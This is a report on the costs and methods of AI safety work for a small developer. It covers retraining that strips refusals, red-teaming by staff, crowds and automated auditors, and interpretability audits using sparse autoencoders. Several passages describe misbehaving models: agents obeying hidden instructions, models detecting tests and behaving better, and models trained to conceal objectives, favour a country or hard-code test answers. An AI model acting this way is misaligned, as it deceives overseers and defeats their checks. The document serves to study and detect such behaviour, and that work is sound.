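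Ranking the pairs with the activation method took 12 hours on one H100, or $48 at $4 an hour. Having a language model grade every pair for toxicity cost about $500. When Xiao and Aranguri removed only 3,000 pairs, the language model's grades worked better, cutting harmful answers to 3.48%, compared with 5.13% for the activation method. The example company could afford both methods, but it would also need somebody who can work with activations, and it would have to repeat the preference tuning to confirm each repair.

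The study covers one family of models and one behaviour. Xiao and Aranguri say they had little choice because the OLMo models are the only recent, competitive ones whose developers release the post-training data and intermediate versions needed for such a check. Similar faults may well exist in models with unreleased post-training data, where outsiders can't trace them.

### Fine-tuning by other developers

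A developer can also unintentionally lose inherited safety training. OpenThinker3 7B is an open reasoning model made by training Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct on 1.2 million examples of mathematics, code and science. Ettinger and colleagues tested both models.

| Test | Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | OpenThinker3 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Safety average | 73.4 | 31.6 |
| HarmBench (plain harmful requests) | 80.1 | 26.7 |
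| DoAnythingNow | 59.0 | 1.8 |
| Harmless look-alikes answered | 99.3 | 99.2 |

The new data didn't have to encourage harmful answers for this to happen; its examples just never called for a refusal. Nvidia's OpenReasoning Nemotron 7B, another reasoning model built on Qwen 2.5, scored 30.3. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the subject matter from that of learning to write long reasoning, but a start-up might teach a model either one.

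Keeping some safety examples in every later round of training is the obvious precaution. If the example company trains on 200,000 examples from its customers, adding about 10,800 safety examples from the public datasets would match Olmo's 5.1% share. No experiment shows that this share is enough for a different model, so the company should rerun its safety tests after each round.

### One payer and many users

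A published recipe is a good example of what economists call a public good, because one developer's use leaves no less for others and nobody can easily be kept from using it. Ai2 spent at least $2.75 million on chips for Olmo 3, and each additional company that downloads the safety data adds almost nothing to the cost.

Open safety data is a public good, which makes it hard to fund. Suppose an update to the data would cost $300,000 and be worth $10,000 to each of 100 companies (these numbers are invented). The update would create $1 million of value, but no single company would pay for it, and each would rather wait for another to do so. The money has to come from someone who doesn't need to recover it.

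Most of Olmo 3's safety prompts come from Tülu 3, which took them from datasets published in 2024. A company that copies them at the end of 2026 is training its model against jailbreaks that are more than two years old, and probably testing it on jailbreaks of the same age. Good scores on those tests show that the model can resist the old attacks, but are weak evidence that it can resist new ones.

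Shared training data passes on its defects as well as its benefits. Every team that downloaded OLMo 2's preference data got the mislabelled pairs, and the analysis that exposed them came out more than a year after the model. Ai2 can correct its own files, but it can't recall the copies others have downloaded or the models they have trained. Ai2 also inherits defects from its own sources. It filtered out answers in which the model claimed to come from another company, reasoning that reflected Chinese political values, and answers that repeated the same phrase dozens of times. It then added 290 prompts that teach Olmo Think its own identity. A company that reuses the data without removing those prompts may end up with a model that identifies itself as Olmo.

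Open release does make repair possible. Xiao and Aranguri needed no permission to find the fault, and anyone can apply their fix.

Licences complicate reuse. Ettinger and colleagues excluded data with non-commercial or unclear licences, and dropped conversations from the ShareGPT collection because of their questionable origin. But GPT-4.1 wrote many of the Instruct answers, so OpenAI's restrictions on developing competing models may apply in addition to the dataset's own licence. A cautious company could keep the prompts and have an open-weight model write new answers, but that model may be a weaker teacher than GPT-4.1.

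### Who uses the recipes and who pays for them

Ai2 reused its safety data from Tülu 3 in Olmo 3. In *WILDTRACE*, Zhang, Liu and Wei (2026) repeated Olmo 3's whole post-training sequence at a Chinese university, starting from the base model with seven billion parameters. They used 32 Nvidia A100 chips, an older type than the H100, with 2.15 million supervised examples, 260,000 preference pairs and 170,000 reinforcement learning prompts. A group without a frontier developer's resources can evidently run the recipe at full scale.

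Commercial use is much harder to see, partly because outsiders struggle to tell which texts a model was trained on. Zhang and colleagues held back some examples from each training stage and tried 12 detection methods on the finished models. Given one example the model had seen and one it hadn't, the best method picked the right one 52.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. One method reached 80% on a model trained with only 10,000 examples, but fell to 50% at 100,000. Pooling weak evidence from thousands of texts might work better, but for now outsiders largely depend on developers to disclose what they used.

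A company that copies the recipe can drop the safety data in a few seconds, because the three datasets are separate files. If *Tulu 3*'s result holds, the model's scores in mathematics, code and knowledge would stay about the same, so a customer would notice the omission only by running safety tests.

Most of the money for these recipes has come from the fortune of Paul Allen, the Microsoft co-founder who started Ai2 in 2014. The Decoder's *Microsoft hires top AI researchers from Allen Institute for AI* reports that the main backer is now the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation created under Allen's instructions. The fund is replacing annual funding with grants for specific proposals, and is likely to favour practical applications over open language models. The US National Science Foundation and Nvidia also support a five-year, $152 million project at Ai2.

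Hanna Hajishirzi, who led the Olmo work, left for Microsoft in 2026 along with Ai2's chief executive, Ali Farhadi. 陳 reports in *開源AI在美國涼了！Ai2大砍投入資金 核心團隊幾乎全員投奔微軟* that Ai2's board chair, Bill Hilf, said a non-profit can hardly compete on charitable money when the largest companies spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a frontier model. The interim chief executive, Peter Clark, promised to honour the commitments to the National Science Foundation and Nvidia.

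Ai2 was still publishing open tools and models on 30 November 2026, including some for training, but new money is available for other subjects. That month, Google gave Ai2 about $5 million for a tool to project climate change, plus $1.8 million in cloud credits, according to *Ai2 gets $5M from Google* (Bishop, 2026).

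## Red-teaming by staff, by crowds and by machines

A company that copies an open training recipe can also copy its safety tests, but those tests are the same for every model and their attacks are becoming outdated. To find out how its own model fails, the company needs a red team. It can use its own staff, hire experts, invite the public or have other models attack it, and the price per attempt differs enormously among these options.

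### From threat list to retest

A red team starts with a list of threats. If the example company sells a customer-service agent, the list might include revealing one customer's data to another, giving dangerous advice about a machine, and obeying instructions hidden in an email. For each threat, the team writes down what counts as a failure, then tries to cause one. It has to record unsuccessful attempts too, or it can't estimate how often the model fails. The developers then retrain the model or add a filter, and the red team tries again.

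Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Security practices in AI development*, describe red-teaming as a cycle in which testers find the gaps that training left and the developer repeats the training on the prompts that exposed them. They argue that no number of cycles can guarantee safety. Their argument comes from software testing, where even a simple program has too many possible paths for anyone to run them all. Testers therefore predict its reliability from a sample, and the prediction depends on assumptions about the paths they didn't run. The problem is worse for a language model because it accepts any text. They add that red-teaming has no settled definition, so a developer that claims to have done it may have hired specialists for a month or asked whichever staff were free to spend an afternoon on it.

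### How many attempts a search takes

Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of attempts of some kind, and each attempt is independent of the others. The probability that n attempts all miss the failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, that probability has to fall to 5%:

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. The table assumes five minutes per attempt and $150 an hour, the cost of a human researcher in Chen and colleagues' study of automated alignment work.

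| Failure rate | Attempts | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 30 | 2.5 | $375 |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 25 | $3,750 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 250 | $37,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 2,500 | $375,000 |

Searching for one kind of failure that occurs in one of every thousand requests of a certain type would cost the example company nearly 2% of its annual budget. Such failures are worth finding if the model has many users, because 100,000 requests of that type a month would produce about 100 failures.

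Fixing the failure costs more than finding it. On average, a tester needs 1,000 attempts, costing $12,500, to find a one-in-a-thousand failure. To show with 95% confidence that a repair has pushed the rate below one in a thousand, the team needs 3,000 new attempts without a failure, which cost $37,500. Replaying the old prompts isn't enough, because the model may have learned to refuse those prompts and little else. The repair also requires new training examples, another preference-tuning job at about $4,600, and fresh checks for lost capability and needless refusals. If any of the 3,000 attempts produces the failure, the team has to repeat much of this work.

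Real attempts aren't independent. A skilled tester learns from each one and may need far fewer than 3/p, while a tester who keeps rewording one idea may need more. Measured success rates still give a sense of scale. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on Crucible, a free site where users try to defeat the protections around language models. Overall, 1.97% of attempts succeeded, ranging from 28.14% on the easiest challenge to 0.03% on the hardest. For the hardest, the formula gives 10,000 attempts, or $125,000 of labour. Crucible's challenges are puzzles, so these rates don't carry over to a commercial model.

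The median Crucible user made 18 attempts in total. At a success rate of 1.97%, 18 attempts have a 30% chance of producing at least one success. A company that gives each employee an hour or two with the model will therefore probably miss fairly common failures.

### Staff and outside experts

Employees know which tools the model can call, what data it can access and what customers ask it to do. But they also share assumptions about how people will use the product, and in a firm of 30 they probably speak only a few languages.

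At $150 an hour, a full-time specialist would take 15% of the example company's budget. Hiring a contractor for ten days at the same rate would cost $12,000 and allow 960 attempts, enough to expose a failure that occurs at least once in about 320 attempts.

Testers need expertise to recognise some failures. A tester without medical training may record an answer as helpful when it gives the wrong dose of a drug. The company would have to hire a pharmacist to check doses and a lawyer to check legal advice, and each would need time to learn how to test a model. Experts in weapons-related knowledge are even harder to find.

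### Crowds and competitions

Crowds can make far more attempts than staff. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic collected 38,961 attacks from 324 paid online workers, about 120 each. At five minutes per attack and $30 an hour (an invented wage), that many attacks would cost about $97,000. A smaller developer can replay such prompts for almost nothing, but the workers wrote them to attack Anthropic's 2022 models and didn't adapt them to anyone else's.

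Competitions pay for results instead of hours. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest that the security company Gray Swan hosted from 8 March to 6 April 2025, with AISI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among the sponsors. Participants tried to make anonymous AI agents with simulated tools carry out specific harmful actions, sometimes by hiding instructions in material the agent would read. They shared $171,800 in prizes for the number of successful attacks, speed and being the first to succeed. Not counting any spending on the platform, that is 8.6% of the example company's budget, enough to hire a specialist for 1,145 hours at $150 an hour.

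Prizes that pay more for more successes give participants a reason to reuse an attack that works instead of looking for a different weakness. The organisers added OpenAI's o3 late in the contest, after participants had already had weeks to practise on the other models, and warn that the late addition may have inflated the success rate against it.

Public exercises can bring in people whom a company would never think of hiring. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) covers a virtual exercise held in autumn 2024 for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The exercise was open to any US resident aged 18 or over and enrolled 457 people to attack three language models. The paper also covers a challenge in Singapore that looked for multilingual and multicultural bias across nine countries and languages.

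Few ready-made safety tests exist for smaller languages. *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) found that the main collection of Norwegian tests combines 24 datasets and has no safety component. A multilingual safety benchmark covers twelve languages, but not Norwegian. A company selling a Norwegian-language assistant would have to write its own test scenarios, whether people or machines then run them.

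### How automated audits work

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduced a free tool in which one model tests another. Anthropic released it in October 2025, and an audit has five steps:

1. A person writes a seed instruction, usually a paragraph describing a scenario. In one of Anthropic's examples, a partner at a wealth-management firm asks for investment advice, and a file reveals that from tomorrow the AI will have orders to put every client into high-risk investments.
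2. An auditor model plays the partner. It also writes the target's instructions, invents the tools the target can use and makes up their results.
3. The target, which is the model under test, responds as it would to a real user. If the conversation leads nowhere, the auditor can return to an earlier point and try another approach.
4. A judge model reads the whole transcript, picks out quotations as evidence and scores the target from 1 to 10 on qualities such as deception and sycophancy.
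5. People read the transcripts with the most worrying scores and revise the seed instruction.

Petri saves a good deal of engineering work. Anthropic once spent more than an afternoon building a test of whether models rely on their written reasoning, then rebuilt it with Petri in about 15 minutes. But people still have to supply the ideas, because Anthropic found that models are poor at inventing realistic scenarios from scratch.

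The companion tool *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) measures how often a model shows one particular behaviour. It works in four stages. A model reads a description of the behaviour, writes scenarios that might bring it out, and plays them through with the target model, and then a judge scores the transcripts. The main result is the share of conversations that score at least 7 out of 10. Gupta and colleagues built tests for four behaviours in a few days and ran them on 16 models, with 100 conversations in each set. By the 3/p rule, 100 conversations will reliably expose a behaviour that occurs at least 3% of the time, so a company worried about rarer behaviour needs a larger set.

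When Anthropic announced the third version of Petri in May 2026, it handed the tool to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that builds evaluation software. Anthropic hopes that moving Petri outside any AI laboratory will make its results more credible. The new version includes Bloom. Microsoft's PyRIT, an older framework, generates attack prompts systematically.

### The price of an automated audit

According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, running the default set of more than 170 scenarios, at up to 30 turns each, takes a few hours and "a non-trivial API spend". *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) gives a rough idea of the amount, though it used a different tool. Its average audit with Claude Sonnet 4 ran for about 24 turns and cost about $1. At that price, 3,000 conversations would cost $3,000, compared with $37,500 for 3,000 human attempts. Petri may cost more because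 a strong judge model also reads each transcript, but even at $5 a conversation the total would be $15,000.

The auditor accounts for most of the cost, since it reprocesses the growing conversation at every turn. Gautam and colleagues ran Petri on a pack of eight Norwegian scenarios and counted 717,000 tokens per run, 65% of them for the auditor. Their own tool, SimpleAudit, used 422,000. To reduce the cost, *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) tested a random 50 of its 149 suitable Petri scenarios.

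Using a cheap auditor is a poor way to save money. Meridian Labs' *Running Audits* calls a weak auditor the most common cause of disappointing audits and recommends the strongest available judge. For most small developers, that means paying a frontier developer for access, and providers may block accounts that generate too many harmful requests.

A company can run everything on its own chips instead. Gautam and colleagues tested local judges of four sizes against GPT-5. The smallest, with four billion parameters, passed or rated as less serious 44% of the failures that GPT-5 had rated severe. Judges with 35 and 122 billion parameters did this for about 10%, and GPT-5 did it for 4% when it judged again. The 35-billion-parameter judge is close in size to the example company's own model, so hardware that runs one can probably run the other. These percentages measure agreement with GPT-5, whose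 ratings may be wrong.

The best auditor depends on the purpose. Gautam and colleagues found that using GPT-5 as the auditor lowered the scores of all the safe models so much that the differences between them disappeared. Such an auditor suits a developer looking for failures but not one choosing between two models.

One run is also too few for a comparison. For safe models, the score from a single run typically differed from the ten-run average by 8.3 points out of 100. With nine runs the gap fell to 0.9 points, partly because those nine runs were also included in the ten-run average.

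### Whether the judge is right

Gupta and colleagues labelled 40 Bloom transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. Claude Opus 4.1 matched the human scores best, with a rank correlation of 0.86 (1 would mean an identical ranking), and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 0.75. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that companies can download, looked less suitable as a judge. The comparison somewhat favours Claude because the team had refined its prompts by studying the mistakes of Claude models. The sample is also small, with only three or four transcripts for each of the 12 behaviours.

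In another check, the team gave models hidden instructions to behave oddly in ten different ways and tested whether Bloom could tell them from ordinary models. It succeeded in nine cases but failed on self-promotion, because the ordinary model promoted itself about as often in the transcripts.

Scores vary between judges and between runs of the same judge. When Anthropic had the same judge score transcripts twice, the two sets of scores typically had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. GPT-5 rated three OpenAI models as less misaligned than other judges did, though it mostly agreed with those judges about other companies' models.

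Even a small rate of false alarms creates work when failures are rare. In an invented example, 3,000 conversations contain three real failures, and the judge catches all three but also flags 1% of the harmless conversations. The company gets 33 flagged transcripts, of which 30 are false alarms. At ten minutes each, reading them takes five and a half hours and costs $825. That is affordable, but a company that relied on the judge's count without reading the transcripts would report 33 failures instead of three.

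Software faults can also distort results. Anthropic accessed two open-weight models, Kimi K2 and gpt-oss-120b, through an outside service and found that they often wrote tool commands in the wrong format. Such a model may fail to do something harmful only because its command didn't work. Meridian Labs advises users to check Petri's scores for failed audits before interpreting the target model's scores.

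### Models that recognise a test

Many capable models can tell when someone is testing them, and may then behave better than they would in ordinary use. Automated audits contain many clues that they are tests. In one of Anthropic's scenarios, the messages carried dates from 2024, before the training data of some of the tested models ended. Automated auditors also wrote differently from real chat users, using the word "curious" 233 times as often and asking 5.8 times as many questions per message.

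Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added two ways to make models less likely to recognise that they are being tested. A second model checks each of the auditor's actions and sends back any that look implausible for rewriting, and people rewrote the existing seed instructions with more concrete detail. On Claude models, the check alone reduced recognition by a median of 37.2% in relative terms, the new instructions alone by 21.7%, and both together by 47.3%, so about half the recognition remained. These figures count only cases in which the model stated in its reasoning that it was in a test, so they omit any recognition it didn't mention.

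The rewriting also put temptations later in the conversation, amid routine material, so some models missed them. Those models' scores for taking drastic action on their own initiative fell, although the models may have been no safer. Petri's third version has an add-on called Dish that runs the test inside the real software and instructions that surround a model in use. A small company should also review its settings, because the plausibility check is off by default.

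It isn't clear how much of this applies to a 32-billion-parameter model. Gautam and colleagues tested models with up to 35 billion parameters and leave open whether recognition matters at those sizes.

A poor simulation can hide failures even if the model doesn't recognise it. *ANCHOR* (2026) presents a rival to Petri that works with real coding agents, which carry out real commands. It reached a harm score of 82.1 on Claude Haiku 4.5, compared with 13.0 for Petri. When ANCHOR's developers gave Petri their own tasks and a stronger auditor model, its best score was 12.9. They attribute the remaining gap to ANCHOR's specially trained auditor and the software around it. The result comes from a competitor, but it suggests that a low Petri score can reflect a weak attacker as well as a safe model. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) adds that results can change with the background material that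 the auditor receives.

### People compared with machines

Mulla and colleagues looked at every pairing of a user with a challenge in the Crucible data and checked whether the user eventually solved it. Those who used any automation succeeded 69.5% of the time, and those who worked only by hand succeeded 47.6% of the time.

The gap probably overstates what automation contributes. Users chose their own approach, and those who can write an attack program may be better at the task anyway. The researchers also had to infer who used automation. They labelled sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual, so people who gave up after a few tries lowered the manual success rate. Dreadnode, the company behind the study, also runs Crucible.

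On some challenges that called for creative reasoning, successful manual users were about five times faster than successful automated ones. More than half of the automated group had combined the two approaches on the same challenge. These users solved 63.1%, compared with 76.9% for pure automation. The difference doesn't show that manual work gets in the way, because some of them may have turned to automation only after failing by hand.

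*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) gives two general reasons to distrust such comparisons between human and automated attacks. Competitions attract many beginners, so the average participant's results are a poor guide to what an expert could do. An automated attack may also make orders of magnitude more attempts than a person, so its success rate per attempt looks poor even if it finds more failures in less time.

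The example company could combine human and automated red-teaming for roughly 1% of its budget. A specialist could spend 80 hours writing scenarios and reading flagged transcripts for $12,000, and running 3,000 automated conversations would add $3,000 to $15,000. The company would benefit from giving some of those hours to people who speak its customers' languages, because an automated judge can only check for harms that someone has described to it.

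### Harm to the people who do the work

Red-teamers spend their days trying to get models to produce violent, hateful or sexual material, and then have to read it. Nvidia spared its HelpSteer3 labellers this by filtering such content out, but a red team can't do the same because its purpose is to elicit that content.

Automation reduces how much people have to read, but it may make what remains more distressing. A tester who works by hand sees many refusals and dull answers between the disturbing ones, while a judge model sorts the transcripts so that people read the worst ones first. Competition participants and online workers may find the work harder to cope with than employees do, because they often work alone and have no employer to move them to another task.

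Limits on exposure slow red-teaming. If the example company allowed each person two hours of this work a day, a 250-hour search would take one employee 125 working days. Five employees could finish it in five weeks, but they make up a sixth of the company.

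## Interpretability audits and the tools released for them

In an interpretability audit, auditors examine a model's internal workings for signs of a hidden aim, such as favouring one country's interests in policy advice, or of a habit that appears only with certain users. Red-teaming instead shows what the model does in situations that testers create.

Interpretability audits require the model's weights, so a small company that builds on an open-weight model can do them, but outsiders can do very little of this work on the leading closed models. Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025), in *The Use of Open Models in Research*, reviewed 137 papers that used closed models and found that researchers almost always only sent prompts and studied the answers.

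### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has a list of numbers called activations, which might be 5,120 numbers long in a model the size of the example company's. No single number has a clear meaning. Many researchers think models represent far more concepts than the list has numbers, by giving each concept a direction that overlaps with others.

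A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to separate these concepts. It turns the list x into a much longer list of feature strengths f, then uses f to rebuild x:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The function σ sets weak features to zero, and x̂ is the rebuilt list. Training adjusts the matrices W and the offsets b. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, presents SAEs with about 80,000 features for a model of width 5,120. Only 50 or 100 of those features are active for any one token.

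Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, trained Google DeepMind's first large set of SAEs to minimise

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty equal to λ times the number of active features. If λ is 0.1, an extra feature that reduces the error by 0.3 lowers the loss by 0.2, while one that reduces the error by only 0.05 raises the loss by 0.05. Training therefore favours using an extra feature only when it reduces the error by more than λ. Without the penalty, the SAE could spread each activation over thousands of features, which would be no easier to read than the original numbers.

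### Finding, naming and testing a feature

*Qwen-Scope* describes a Qwen3 model that unexpectedly mixed Chinese into its answer to an English prompt. The Qwen team ranked the SAE's features by how active they were during the answer, and feature 6159, which they identified as a Chinese-language feature, stood out. To name features in bulk, researchers collect the passages that most activate each one and ask a stronger language model what those passages have in common.

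A name is only a guess until somebody changes the feature and watches what happens. The usual test replaces the model's activation h with

h′ = h + αd

where d is the feature's direction and α sets the strength of the change. A negative α suppresses the feature. When the Qwen team suppressed feature 6159, the Chinese text disappeared and the model answered in English.

Other features are easier to misname. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for a refusal feature in small Qwen3 models, using a request for a hacking guide and a refusal to answer it. When they strengthened the feature they found in the four-billion-parameter model, refusals of unsafe prompts in the XSTest benchmark rose from 68.5% to 95.0%, but refusals of safe prompts that resemble them also rose, from 3.2% to 51.6%. An auditor who had labelled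 this feature "recognises a harmful request" would have been wrong, because it largely drives refusal itself. The experiment counted any answer containing a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" as a refusal, so it couldn't separate considered refusals from other answers that used those phrases.

### The cost of training SAEs

To train an SAE, a developer runs the model over a large amount of text and records its activations. For one layer of width 5,120 and a billion tokens, at two bytes per number, the storage needed is

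5,120 × 1,000,000,000 × 2 bytes ≈ 10 TB

A model with 64 such layers would need about 655 TB. Lieberum and colleagues trained each SAE on 4 to 16 billion tokens and used four bytes per number instead of two, which doubles the storage.

The table estimates what the work would cost the example company, assuming that its model has 64 layers of width 5,120. The estimate uses eight billion tokens, two bytes per number and 81,920 features per layer. Running a model takes about two calculations per parameter per token, and training an SAE takes about six. An H100 does roughly 400 trillion calculations a second in practice and costs $4 an hour. The prices for storage ($20 per terabyte per month) and for naming a feature (one cent) are assumptions.

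| Item | One layer | All 64 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Running the model over the text | $1,420 | $1,420 |
| Storing the activations for a month | $1,640 | $105,000 |
| Training the SAEs | $110 | $7,200 |
| Naming the features | $820 | $52,000 |
| Total | About $4,000 | About $166,000 |

One layer costs 0.2% of the company's annual budget, and all 64 cost about 8%, most of it for storage. Lieberum and colleagues found that storing activations for 10 to 100 days was at least ten times cheaper than producing them again, but they warn that this depends on the infrastructure. At the prices in the table, a company that wanted every layer would spend less by training on activations as the model produces them than by storing them.

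These figures cover only one attempt with settings that happen to work. A developer doesn't know the best λ in advance, so Lieberum and colleagues trained several SAEs at each location. Their main release has more than 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 counting the different levels of sparsity. They also report that researchers don't agree on how to measure an SAE's quality, which makes it hard for a newcomer to know when to stop. Three months of an engineer's time at $150 an hour would add $72,000.

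The 2024 project used more than 20% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. By the table's assumptions, that is about 44,000 H100-hours, or $175,000. The project also stored about 20 pebibytes of activations, which would cost $450,000 a month at the assumed price. For its successor, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), Google DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes and trained over a trillion parameters. Storing that much for a month would cost $2.2 million, more than the example company's annual budget.

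### What developers have released

A small developer can avoid nearly all of this cost if a larger one has already released SAEs for the right model.

| Suite | Models | Layers covered | Version of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope 2 | All Gemma 3 sizes, 270 million to 27 billion parameters | All | Includes tools for the chat versions |
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | All | Base |
| Qwen-Scope | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, 1.7 to 35 billion parameters | All | Base, except for Qwen3.5-27B (chat) |
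| Qwen3-Instruct SAE | Qwen3 1.7B, 4B and 8B | All for the two smaller models, nine for the largest | Chat |

With *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) also released their software for training SAEs and interpreting features. The last suite in the table comes from the refusal experiment. Its developers, most of them at Alibaba, had 14 Nvidia H20 chips. By June 2026 they had covered only nine layers of the eight-billion-parameter model, and they promised that month to release the weights within months.

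Gemma Scope 2 also includes transcoders, which imitate the computation in part of the model instead of rebuilding its activations. Researchers use them to trace how features in one layer affect features in later layers, which is called circuit tracing. Anthropic released an open-source library for circuit tracing in 2025.

Users can try some of these tools without their own chips. Neuronpedia's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) is an online demo of safety-relevant features and circuits in Gemma 3. Neuronpedia also offers a circuit tracer, a way to steer models with features, and an API for fetching feature descriptions. A company that uses a suite with ready-made descriptions doesn't have to pay to label the features.

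However, each SAE works for only one layer of one model. Two models can represent the same concept in different directions, and their layers may differ in width. None of the suites in the table covers Olmo 3 32B or Qwen3-32B, so a company that built on either would have to train its own SAEs. If it built on Gemma 3 27B or Qwen3.5-27B, it could download SAEs for every layer. A company that expects to audit its model should check what tools exist before it chooses a base model.

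### How well SAEs survive further training

Even with a suitable base model, the company changes the activations when it retrains the model. Researchers often check an old SAE by replacing the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measuring how much worse the model predicts text. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports this test for an SAE from the first Gemma Scope. The added loss was 0.863 on the base version of Gemma 2 2B, for which Google DeepMind had trained the SAE, and 0.886 on the chat version, an increase of less than 3%. However, the test used ordinary web text, and an auditor would mostly care about conversations, where a chat model differs more from its base.

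*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) found much larger changes after fine-tuning Gemma 3 1B. Chopra trained separate copies on 2,000 examples each of logical inference, mathematics and refusals of harmful requests, then compared each copy with the original using SAEs from Gemma Scope 2. A cosine similarity of 1 means no change in direction.

| Training data | Raw activations, layer 22 | SAE features, layer 7 | SAE features, layer 22 |
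|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.557 |
| Mathematics | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.708 |
| Refusals | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.707 |

The features changed far more than the raw activations, especially in the later layer. Part of this difference may come from the SAE's threshold, since a small change in the activations can switch a feature on or off. The scores don't show whether the features' names became wrong. A Chinese-language feature could be stronger or weaker than before and still respond only to Chinese. But the example company might train on 100 times as many examples as Chopra did, so its engineers should retest an old feature before trusting its name.

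Compression seems to do less damage. Some companies prune a model, deleting many of its weights to make it cheaper to run. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) measured how much of the variation in Gemma 3 1B's activations an official SAE failed to reproduce. The share rose from 1.1% to 2.4% after a careful method removed half the weights, and to 7.7% after a cruder one. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) found that the original SAE worked nearly as well on a pruned Gemma 2 2B as one trained from scratch.

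Frontier developers also reuse SAEs. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the base version of GPT-4o and applied it to conversations with later versions.

Training a new SAE on the retrained model may not be an improvement. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared SAEs for base models with SAEs for fine-tuned ones. The SAEs for fine-tuned models had lower reconstruction error on average, but those for base models were far better at detecting machine-written text. A company that chose its SAE by reconstruction error would have picked the less useful one. It would learn more by training a known unwanted behavior into a copy of its model and checking whether the SAE helps an auditor find it.

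Adapting an existing SAE might be cheap. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, added a short final stage of training on 25 million tokens, in which the SAE learns to preserve the model's predictions as well as its activations. This removed 20% to 50% of the added loss, and would cost the example company about $13 of chip time per layer. But Karvonen was correcting errors from ordinary SAE training, and the same stage may not repair an SAE whose model has since changed.

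### What audits have found

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested auditing as a game. They trained a model to exploit flaws in the way training rewards models, and to conceal that objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Such games are difficult to repeat, because people who have learned the answer can't play again.

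Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent and built 56 models for it to investigate, all based on Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours. One model slips into favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another praises everything that Anthropic researchers show it but treats other users normally. The team taught the behaviours through either sample conversations or documents describing the model, and also trained the models not to confess.

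The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most tests it also had one other tool. It investigated until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses. It succeeded if any guess was right. The agent made 16 runs with each combination of model and tool.

| Tool in addition to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text completion, with varied prompts from a second model | 58.0% |
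| Writing the user's next message, with varied prompts from a second model | 53.2% |
| Fixing the first words of the answer, with varied prompts from a second model | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Summaries and transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't use the model's internals. Text completion, for instance, drops the usual chat format and has the model continue a piece of raw text, where it may reveal something it has learned not to say as an assistant. Without the second model, the same three techniques scored much lower, about 35%, partly because the agent often ignored them. The agent never used text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

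SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model. They did help with some behaviours, such as a bias against regulating AI in one of the models that had learned from documents. The agent found this bias in only one of 16 runs by chatting, but in eight with an SAE, whose active features included ones for AI governance and criticism of government. Two of the questioning tools found it in 15 runs each.

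In another case, the agent failed to use a good clue from the SAE. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the tests' expected answers. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent then asked generic questions about puzzles and code. A skilled person might have followed the clue, and Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that more capable agents may make better use of such tools.

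The result gives the example company a reason to start with questions. The earlier audits with Claude Sonnet 4 cost about $1 per run. At that price, 100 runs would cost about $100, plus the cost of running the company's own model. Training SAEs for one layer would cost 40 times as much and require someone who can interpret them.

### Probes and other cheap uses of activations

A developer who already knows what to look for can use a probe, which is a small classifier that reads a model's activations:

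p = σ(w · x + b)

Here σ turns any score into a probability, and p is the probability that the activation x comes from, say, a deceptive answer. The developer collects labelled examples of deceptive and honest answers and fits the weights w and the offset b. For a layer of width 5,120, the probe has 5,121 parameters, while an SAE with 81,920 features has about 840 million.

Storing one activation from each of 10,000 examples takes about 100 megabytes. If each example has 500 tokens, running the example company's model on all of them costs less than $1. Human labels would cost $10,000 to $100,000 at $1 to $10 each, the range Lambert gives for human preference labels, but the company could have a judge model write most of them.

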